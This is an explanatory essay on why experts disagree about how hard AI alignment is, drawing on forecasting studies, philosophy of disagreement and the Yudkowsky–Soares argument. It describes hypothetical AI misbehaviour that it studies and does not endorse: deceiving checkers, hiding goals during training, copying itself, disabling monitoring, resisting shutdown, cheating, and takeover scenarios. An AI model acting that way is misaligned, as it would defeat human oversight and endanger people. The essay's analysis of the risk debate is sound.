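# Deep disagreement about how hard AI alignment is

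## What alignment difficulty means and when a disagreement about it is deep

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing those goals into it as rules. They adjust a vast number of internal settings until the system's outputs score well on examples they have chosen, and they rely on the resulting behaviour to carry over to situations the examples left out. A system's generalization is how it behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on.

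Alignment difficulty is how much effort, time and new science it takes to align AI systems more capable than humans. Nobody has yet tried to align a system that outperforms people in every field, so every estimate relies on argument, comparison with other cases or experiments with weaker systems. Pessimists expect present methods to fail on systems more capable than humans. People who hold the technology view expect gradual engineering and institutions to keep AI safe, as they have with other powerful technologies. People who hold the empirical view think the difficulty is unknown and that researchers should estimate it mainly from experiments on successive AI models.

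Developers and governments have to act before anyone knows who is right. If aligning advanced AI takes decades of science that nobody has done, a company that builds it with present methods will probably lose control of it, and a government has good reason to stop the attempt until the science exists. If ordinary engineering is enough, stopping it delays medicines and other benefits for little gain in safety, and may let a less careful developer take the lead. The disagreement also affects research funding, because a funder who expects present methods to fail will want to pay for new ones rather than for refinements.

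### Fixing the terms

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers mean different things by "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, found three such meanings in the research literature. Some researchers call an AI system aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks people give it. Others call a system misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen harmful social trends. A third group is concerned with takeover and asks whether a very capable system steers the world towards outcomes that people do not want.

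The same work can count as progress under one concept and as a setback under another. Reducing a model's hallucinations (its confident false statements) makes it more reliable and may cut misinformation. But researchers worried about takeover may object because it also makes the model more competent, and a more competent model could be better at deceiving the people who check it. Jha and colleagues see a practical problem for regulators, because the European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent and calls for suitable tools to evaluate models, but its passages on auditing do not separate the concepts. An official could commission an audit for demographic bias when the worry was whether a system can copy itself without permission.

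Suppose Miriam claims that alignment is hard and Tom denies it. Tom is thinking of chatbots, which follow most instructions and refuse many harmful requests, while Miriam is thinking of a system more capable than humans in every field. Once they specify which system they mean, part of the disagreement goes away, because Tom never meant to use chatbots as evidence that a system like Miriam's would be easy to align.

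Specialists also talk past one another in this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 participants, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. One item concerned AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals. According to an AI-generated summary of the comments, one expert argued from what the leading models could do by 2030, while others called the risk implausible with current architectures. These claims are about different systems, so both could be true.

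Miriam and Tom still need a standard for what counts as aligned. On a strict reading, any departure from the intended goals is a failure of alignment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. This system is misaligned to a degree, but nobody needs to fear it. Tom would readily agree that perfect alignment is out of reach, and Miriam would not think this settled their disagreement in her favour. Thorstad also notes that authors differ over whether alignment applies to a system's goals or to its behaviour. A system with bad goals but no chance to act on them would pass only a test of behaviour. Miriam and Tom agree to judge behaviour, and they require that the system make no attempt to take power over people.

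Tom doubts that anyone will build such a system before 2080, and much of his calm came from this doubt rather than from his views on alignment. So they make the claim conditional on a company building the system by 2045.

They also have to agree on a level of effort, since a few companies in a race may fail to solve a problem that the world could solve with fifty years of patient work. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) handles this by comparison. One of the six premises in its case for concern is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned systems that are still superficially attractive to deploy. Nate Soares, who reviewed the report, expected companies and governments to respond so badly that people could fail at alignment even if it were not all that hard. Miriam's view is close to his, whereas Tom had pictured a careful and generous effort.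 They agree to assume the safety methods and budgets that leading companies have today.

Miriam and Tom can now both judge the claim that if a company builds an AI system more capable than humans in every field by 2045, with today's safety methods and budgets, the system will attempt to take power over people. Miriam gives this a probability of 75% and Tom gives it 5%. They are still 70 percentage points apart after agreeing on the system, the standard, the date and the effort.

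Real reviewers have disagreed this widely. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked for comments on a draft of his report, and he published them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. For the premise about alignment difficulty, Daniel Kokotajlo gave 75%, Ben Garfinkel 15% and David Thorstad 0.1%. The reviewers had not agreed on the wording beforehand, and some asked for clearer definitions, so part of the spread may be verbal. But only a great deal of misreading could account for all of it. Garfinkel, for example, had a reason that concerned the machines themselves. He thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that do not seek power.

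How likely someone thinks it is that alignment is hard does not determine how likely they think catastrophe is. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares Carlsmith's estimates with those that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, made in May 2023. The superforecasters thought alignment difficulty more likely than he did, at 58% against his 40%. But they gave all six premises together only 1%, against his 5%, because they gave much lower numbers to the later premises. For example, they gave 5% to the step from harmful failures to the disempowerment of humanity, and he gave it 40%. So someone can consistently believe that alignment is very hard and that catastrophe is unlikely, and an argument against catastrophe may not show that alignment is any easier.

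### A test for disputes about words

There is a more systematic way to do what Miriam and Tom did by trial and error. A verbal dispute is one that disappears once both sides use the key words in the same sense. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and some campers argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. The campers agree about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once someone separates the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

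Chalmers's method of elimination tests whether a dispute is verbal without relying on definitions, which are often hard to state. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and if they cannot, it probably was. Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that the language has no other way to state the issue, as might happen with "good" in a language with no other moral terms.

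The test gives different results in two of his cases. People who argue over whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet have a harder time finding anything to disagree about once they drop the word "planet". Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, concludes that the right thing to do with a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over.

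Miriam and Tom can apply the test by giving up the words "alignment", "aligned", "misaligned", "hard" and "difficult". Their sentence about 2045 contains none of these words, and they still give it probabilities of 75% and 5%. A sceptic could suspect that they mean different things by "take power". Chalmers's answer is to repeat the procedure, so they drop that phrase too and list acts: the system copies itself to computers outside its developers' control, disables the software that monitors it, or gathers money and allies to prevent a shutdown. If Tom had been thinking only of an armed coup and Miriam of any unauthorised copy, their probabilities will now move closer together.

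If the numbers hardly change, the original disagreement was partly verbal, and the rest is a disagreement about how a certain kind of machine would behave. This conclusion applies only to this pair. Chalmers stresses that a sentence is not verbal or substantive by itself, since one pair of people may disagree over it for reasons of language and another pair for reasons of fact. Finding two people whose disagreement was verbal therefore doesn't show that the alignment debate as a whole is verbal.

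### When the remaining disagreement is deep

*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) measures the size of a disagreement as the absolute difference between two people's probabilities for the same claim. For Miriam and Tom, the remaining disagreement is |0.75 − 0.05| = 0.70. But its cause could be ordinary. Tom may not have read the relevant experiments, or Miriam may have multiplied her probabilities wrongly. Either of them may have a salary or reputation that depends on the answer and may be holding back inconvenient facts. More information can correct ignorance, and checking the work again can correct carelessness. If someone is acting in bad faith, other people can at least point to the facts that person has suppressed.

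The philosopher Robert Fogelin (1985, reprinted 2005), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, treated all of these as failures within normal argument, where people share many background beliefs and preferences, as well as procedures for settling disagreements. In his example, two baseball fans who disagree about whether Rod Carew or George Brett hit more triples last year look it up in the record book, and a fan who will not accept the record book is not worth arguing with. Fogelin calls such a person pig-headed, meaning that he clings to a position against reasons whose force he would recognise if he had less at stake. Such a dispute can be heated and go on forever without being deep.

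Deep disagreement is different because everyone involved may be informed, careful and honest. Fogelin defines it as arising from "a clash of framework propositions", which are basic commitments that people rely on in their other arguments but rarely argue for. One of his examples is the American dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents object that quotas are unfair to individuals, because some people who benefit have never suffered from prejudice and some who lose out have never gained from it. Supporters reply that one group aimed the prejudice at another, so the injured group has a claim against the group that injured it. The two sides can accept all the same historical facts and statistics and still disagree, because opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. Fogelin thought that no argument could settle a clash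 of this kind, but other philosophers dispute this.

His main examples are moral, and they don't obviously carry over to a question about what a machine will do. Later philosophers have widened the idea. Bondy and Godden (2021), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on disagreement, report several competing accounts of what makes a disagreement deep. On Klemens Kappel's account, a disagreement is deep when a local dispute is bound up with more general ones about which evidence is relevant, which standards of argument apply or how to investigate the subject at all. A disagreement about alignment difficulty is deep in this sense if it comes from conflicting basic commitments about what counts as evidence or as a good starting point. Depth is also a matter of degree, which Bondy and Godden describe as how far down two people must go before they reach common ground.

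People who disagree about a factual question can each count the same evidence as support for their view. Oktar and colleagues give an example from astronomy. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe and those who put the Sun there could both observe that the stars look the same size all year round. The first group expected this because in their model the stars are always equally far away. The second group expected it too, because they thought the stars were so distant that the Earth's orbit makes no visible difference. A report that a chatbot behaved well in a test may likewise fail to settle a disagreement about alignment, if one reader takes it as a sign of good goals and another expects the same behaviour from a system that knows it is being tested.

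Fogelin added in a note that clashing preferences can also produce deep disagreement. Such a difference in values can explain why two people who both put a risk at 5% disagree about whether it is worth taking, but it does not explain why Miriam and Tom give different probabilities to the same event.

Jha and colleagues observe that almost no one wants an AI takeover, so researchers who set that concern aside must do so because they find a takeover implausible. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reached a similar result from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The researchers paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and used language models to identify the disagreements underlying each conflict. Only 11.1% of these were about values, while about two-thirds were about causes and forecasts. In one pair, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated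 human extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about whether capabilities will arrive gradually and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, which the researchers tried to account for by having the models fill in missing premises. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content.

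### Where the remainder could come from

Two terms from probability theory make it easier to see how a gap outlasts shared evidence. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, a person converts the prior into odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio:

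odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Miriam's 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and Tom's 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose they see an experimental result and agree that it is four times as probable if their sentence about 2045 is true as if it is false. Miriam's odds become 12 to 1, or about 92%. Tom's become 4 to 19, or about 17%. Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from 70 percentage points to about 75. Tom would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 57 to reach Miriam's original 75%.

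Priors often come from a reference class, the set of past cases that a person uses to estimate what will happen in a new one. Which class to use is seldom obvious when the new case is as unusual as a machine more capable than its makers. People who want to find the source of their disagreement look for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute. If Tom would go from 5% to 50% on learning that a model had hidden its goals from its developers throughout training, then whether models do this is a crux for him. It may not be a crux for Miriam, who may already expect models to do this.

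The remaining disagreement has four possible sources. People may start with different priors about whether a very capable system would turn against its makers. They may choose different reference classes, with one person comparing AI to earlier technologies and another to the arrival of a new species. They may weigh theory and experiment differently. They may also disagree about how well training generalizes. Thorstad thinks serious errors become less likely as training covers a wider range of situations, while pessimists doubt this will hold for systems more capable than the people training them.

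These sources of disagreement interact. A reference class supplies a prior, and a person's trust in theory affects how much an experiment can change it. Someone who believes that tests on weaker systems reveal almost nothing about stronger ones will set the likelihood ratio of each test close to one, so even a long run of good results will barely change their estimate.

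## Studies of what still divides people who understand each other

Priors, reference classes and attitudes to experiment can explain disagreement only between people who know the arguments, and many AI specialists don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) 63% said they had never heard of, or had only heard of, instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Only 2% said the same about logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

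Field also asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, and found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" compare it to other software. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" think future systems will be more like a species than a tool, and they expect sufficiently advanced ones to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

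Respondents who knew less about AI safety leaned towards the tool outlook. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. If ignorance explains this difference, teaching people the arguments should shrink it, and that part of the disagreement isn't deep.

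The link is fairly weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so knowledge of the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. It's also unclear which causes which, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Field tried to test this by randomly giving each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance. The readings took under five minutes, so this doesn't show that longer study would also fail to change opinions.

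The sample is another problem. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded. Only about ten respondents were AI safety researchers, and most of those researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

Two other groups had already tried studying for much longer, and their views barely changed. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, show that they can state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The institute had run a forecasting tournament the year before. The median AI expert in it put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many tournament participants had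 hardly met the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues designed the new project partly to test such complaints. They published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and later in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). They recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved this second group.

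The sceptics had a reading list on existential risk from AI, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarized each other's views and then tried to identify cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

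The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and prosperous would not count.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
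| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest to highest | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower probability than the least worried member of the concerned group. The median sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to move from 0.12% to 20%.

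Even the small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers or the public had responded to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to take an interest. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which is a change of opinion about the outcome but not obviously about alignment. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. (A sixth went up only to correct a typing error.)

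At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and the answers suggest that the two groups understood each other. The sceptics said that killing everyone is hard, that extinction would take many separate failures and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Concerned participants listed much the same points for the sceptics' side. The sceptics could also explain the concerned participants' arguments that alignment is technically difficult, that competition makes developers careless and that past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented.

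The sceptics' version of the concerned case left out an argument that concerned participants had made, that survival would require many things to go right. A reader pointed out the omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarize an argument, and that reaching it may take longer than eight weeks.

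Other readers disagreed about what the sceptics' stubbornness proved. One thought that if careful people spend dozens of hours on a complicated argument and still reject it, the argument is probably weaker than its supporters believe. Another replied that the researchers had picked these people because they were sceptical. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters in the earlier tournament had not been picked for their views on AI and they barely moved either. But anyone who was still below 1% after the tournament had already heard and rejected some of the arguments, which makes them a hard group to persuade. The same worry applies to the concerned participants, whom the researchers chose partly because they could present the concerned view well.

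### Agreement about the near future

Different expectations about AI over the next few years seem to explain only part of the disagreement between people who understand each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues asked concerned participants and sceptics for their forecasts on the assumption that a particular event would happen by 2030. If the groups disagreed only about which events would happen, these forecasts would be similar, but they were far apart. If major powers declared war, for example, the median concerned participant would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40%, and the median sceptic would put it at 0.2%. The other questions left large gaps too, and learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic.

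At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Thomas Larsen, Sayash Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. In April of that year, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly becomes far more capable than people. In the same month, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did.

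Carlini then brought the two groups of authors together to write a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025. They first defined "strong AGI", a term that had caused a lot of confusion, as AI that can learn, adapt, generalize, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Such AI could do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within a decade.

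They still disagreed about whether strong AGI will arrive so soon. The *AI 2027* team thinks it more likely than not, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't produce strong AGI in the laboratory by scaling up language models, and that it would take a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

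Both groups thought AI systems could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and this agreement makes their disagreement harder to settle. When a system does so, the result is about equally likely under either view, so neither group has much reason to change its mind. They disagree about how well a benchmark score predicts useful work outside the test. Narayanan and Kapoor think it predicts very little, while *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks as important evidence about when AI will automate AI research.

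The sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration also disagreed more about when AI would cause serious harm than about whether it would. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or a severe fall in wellbeing. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of them and the median concerned participant gave 40%, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.12% and 20%.

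Some of the gap between concerned and sceptical participants comes from the choice of 2100 as the end date and from a definition that leaves out most disasters. But a gap remains under a looser definition. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

The two groups differed most over what would happen after AI surpassed people. The median concerned participant expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Yet the median sceptic was also 90% confident that AI would have better-than-human cognition by 2100. Together, the sceptics' forecasts seem to allow for centuries in which AI thinks better than people without displacing them. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical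 capabilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. The institute lists the sceptics' reasons among the questions for further research.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues found that differences in worldview beyond AI lay behind these forecasts. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so they needed a lot of persuading that humanity could disappear within a few decades. The concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other animals. Large mammals died out on most continents when humans spread across the world, and on this comparison humanity is in serious trouble as soon as something much more intelligent appears.

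The sceptics also doubted that arguments with several steps are much use for predicting the future, while the concerned group gave them more weight. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a catastrophe needs five things to go wrong, and each has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival instead needs five things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the probability of survival is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the probability of catastrophe is about 41%.

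Both sums are valid. They differ because one person expects survival unless several things go wrong, and the other expects catastrophe unless several things go right. A concerned participant with the alias Yael summarised the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and the concerned case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". The sceptics left the argument that non-extinction is conjunctive out of their summary, so they may not have fully understood the other view on this point.

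It isn't clear that people who worry about AI trust long arguments in general. One reader of the institute's summary pointed out that they might trust such arguments only on this subject, which would look like special pleading. Another suggested that they need long arguments because of the position they hold. A sceptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened, whereas someone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will come, which usually takes several steps. If so, the two sides really disagree about the reference class, and their attitudes to theory follow from that. The institute hopes to find out whether the same people would split in the same way on other topics, and whether trust in theoretical arguments is associated with accurate forecasting.

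The two groups also relied on different people. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for the median sceptic was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk. If they did, the median sceptic would give catastrophe a 1% chance, and if they didn't, 0.02%. For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether highly respected alignment researchers would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if the researchers did, and would put it at about 32% if they didn't.

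Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating their peers as a source of information than conforming. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something surprising. This is a sensible way to use other people's judgment, but it can keep a disagreement going, because each group is waiting for people on its own side to change their minds. The median sceptic would stay at 0.10% whether or not alignment researchers changed their minds, though that change was presumably towards less worry, and a sceptic at 0.10% has little room to fall. The choice of whom to trust also comes close to what Fogelin meant by a framework proposition, since it determines whose testimony counts as evidence and people seldom argue for it.

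Some of the differences may have nothing to do with evidence. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and early reviewers of the report wondered whether the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Any explanation based on personality is a guess, because nobody measured it.

### The premises on which speakers part

With 22 participants, it's hard to know whether these patterns hold more widely. Koçak and colleagues studied many more people in much less depth. The September 2026 version of their study covers podcast interviews from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's case into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment.

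The interviews contained 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and removed the 40 pairs in which both came from the same speaker, which left 9,182. They then used models to judge whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in each pair. The models classified 82.0% of the pairs as inconsistent, so these optimists and pessimists were mostly contradicting each other rather than talking about different things. For conclusions about AI and human relationships, only 25.7% of the pairs conflicted.

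The models then searched for premises that each pair clashed on. A clash counted as a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, clashed on seven points, but four depended on whether AI capabilities will arrive gradually. In one of those four, LeCun compares AI safety to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

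| Type of premise | Share of root clashes | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Speakers spent a lot of time on facts but clashed over them about half as often as expected from the time spent. They clashed over forecasts more than twice as often. Definitions account for only 4% of the roots of disagreement, which suggests that clarifying terms would not help this debate much.

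That figure may be too low. The speakers in most pairs never talked to each other, so nobody asked them to clarify their words. If two guests have different systems in mind, as Miriam and Tom did at first, a model could record conflicting forecasts when the guests are really using the same word for different things. The coding also depends heavily on the language models. People checked how well the models extracted the arguments, but for the later sorting into root types, the evidence of reliability is how often the models agreed with one another.

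More seriously, the labels don't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this, and they classified disputes over whether some evidence or method gives good grounds for a belief as clashes of values. The 11.1% may therefore include some of the disagreements that philosophers would call deep. The investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that claims about existential risk from AI are unfalsifiable and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. The models labelled his demand for extraordinary proof as a value judgment, but it's a rule about evidence.

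Disputes about reference classes appear throughout the other categories. One of the three roots of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is whether the historical pattern of people developing countermeasures to each new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The models labelled this a factual clash, but both men could agree on every event in the history of technology and still disagree about whether it's the right history to use.

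The study gives a little support to Rosenberg and colleagues' finding about long arguments. Pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47, and pessimists still used more after the researchers controlled for topic, profession and date. But on any given topic the two sides used a similar mix of premise types, which doesn't fit the idea that optimists argue from facts and pessimists from theory.

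### How much of this is about alignment

Most of these studies measured opinions about the overall danger from AI, and alignment difficulty is only one part of that. Rosenberg and colleagues listed four main disagreements between their groups: how soon AI will be far more capable than people in every field, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Only the one about goals is directly about alignment.

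Many of the sceptics seem to have had reasons other than easy alignment for their low forecasts. The median participant in each group gave a 5% chance of a solution to alignment by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 2% if a solution arrived by then and about 24% if it didn't, while the median sceptic gave 0.10% in both cases. These were quick estimates, and a sceptic could have expected a solution later in the century, but the sceptics' low forecasts don't appear to have depended on an early one. This fits with how superforecasters rated Carlsmith's premises in the same month.

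The podcast arguments mix the two questions in the same way. Ten guests were optimistic because they saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, which has no bearing on how hard it would be to align one. Five argued that AI will lack the drive to dominate because people design it and evolution does not, which is a claim about alignment that a pessimist would have to answer.

The joint statement addresses the question more directly. Its authors all agree that alignment is unsolved for current systems, and that on the current trajectory AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They also agree that no one should rely on alignment alone as a defence. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help manage the effects of using it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept this for weaker systems, but they expect those controls to fail as AI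 becomes increasingly superhuman, so they think solving alignment itself is extremely important for strong AGI.

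## The case for great difficulty: AI as a new species

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that nobody is close to solving alignment and that building superhuman AI anyway would kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default.

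Their standard for success is low. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to the book, they say "alignment is hard" means that it is hard to build a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AI that completed one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Thorstad's system that cares slightly too much about green tea would far exceed this standard.

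They think the problem is solvable, and they expect that researchers with many decades and unlimited retries would find methods that work. Soares wrote in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022) that people can solve technical problems this hard when they try, and that he was losing hope because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts. Some of their pessimism is therefore about effort, so Miriam and Tom had to assume the same level of effort before they could compare their views.

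### From training to extinction

The argument begins with a limit on how developers train AI. They can score a system's behavior but can't directly score its goals, and many different goals could produce the same high-scoring answers. Suppose a company trains a model to help its users. The finished model might care about the users, their approval, or some odd feature that good answers happened to share during training. If the model would give the same answers in each case, it would also get the same scores, so the company couldn't use the scores to tell which model it had built.

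In an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) ("If I'm right, there will be no survivors"), Soares said that AI systems learn tendencies rather than follow instructions. Developers train them on hundreds of millions of hard problems, he said, and the systems pick up whatever behaviour helps, including hoarding resources and cheating.

The next step in the argument is that a capable system will pursue whatever goals it ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish to show that this doesn't require consciousness. Stockfish finds moves that lead to victory, and if its opponent blocks one route, it finds another. They say that whether it "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that we need to know whether an AI really wants things in order to predict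 what it will do. We can predict Stockfish's chess without settling that question, but Stockfish does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off. The example therefore shows only that a machine can pursue a narrow goal very well, and Yudkowsky and Soares need a further claim about machines with general abilities.

Yudkowsky had defended such a claim in written conversations with the researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. He distinguished shallow patterns of problem-solving from deep ones, and argued that an AI able to do world-changing scientific work would need the deep kind. It would have to foresee obstacles and find ways around them, a skill that is useful for almost any goal. Ngo was less sure. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), he noted that AIs had solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected. If that continued,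 AI could do a lot of difficult work without becoming an all-purpose planner. Ngo's argument is less reassuring now that AI agents carry out programming tasks that take hours, because these agents are much more general than a chess program.

The third step is that most goals leave no room for people, although how to count possible goals is controversial. Nearly every large project needs energy and materials, and humans are using both. An AI that cared about people would leave them what they need, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why it probably wouldn't care. They think human kindness depended on accidents of our history. Our ancestors needed to predict other members of the tribe, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model. They didn't fully separate the feelings they imagined from their own, which may be why you wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe.

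An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it can't take this shortcut and has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their story about empathy is a guess and that the truth is probably more complicated. They also think culture played a role. For example, they think belief in a God who made all people equal helped end slavery, and they doubt that another species would have responded to the same ideas in the same way. If kindness depended on all of this, developers can't expect to produce it just by raising an AI like a child.

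The last step in the argument is that the more capable side gets its way. *The Problem*, by MIRI's Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), argues that AI won't stop at the human level. It cites the board game Go, where AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. It expects AI to become superhuman in science, economics and war soon after reaching human-level generality. Soares thinks such a system wouldn't need to hate people to eliminate them, because people would lose if it competed with them for resources. In his view, today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and humanity will get no second chance once they can succeed.

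### Why compare AI with a species

People who accept this argument often compare AI with a new species. *The Selfish Machine* describes what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than people, but their future depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. If AI becomes much more intelligent than we are, we could end up in the gorillas' position.

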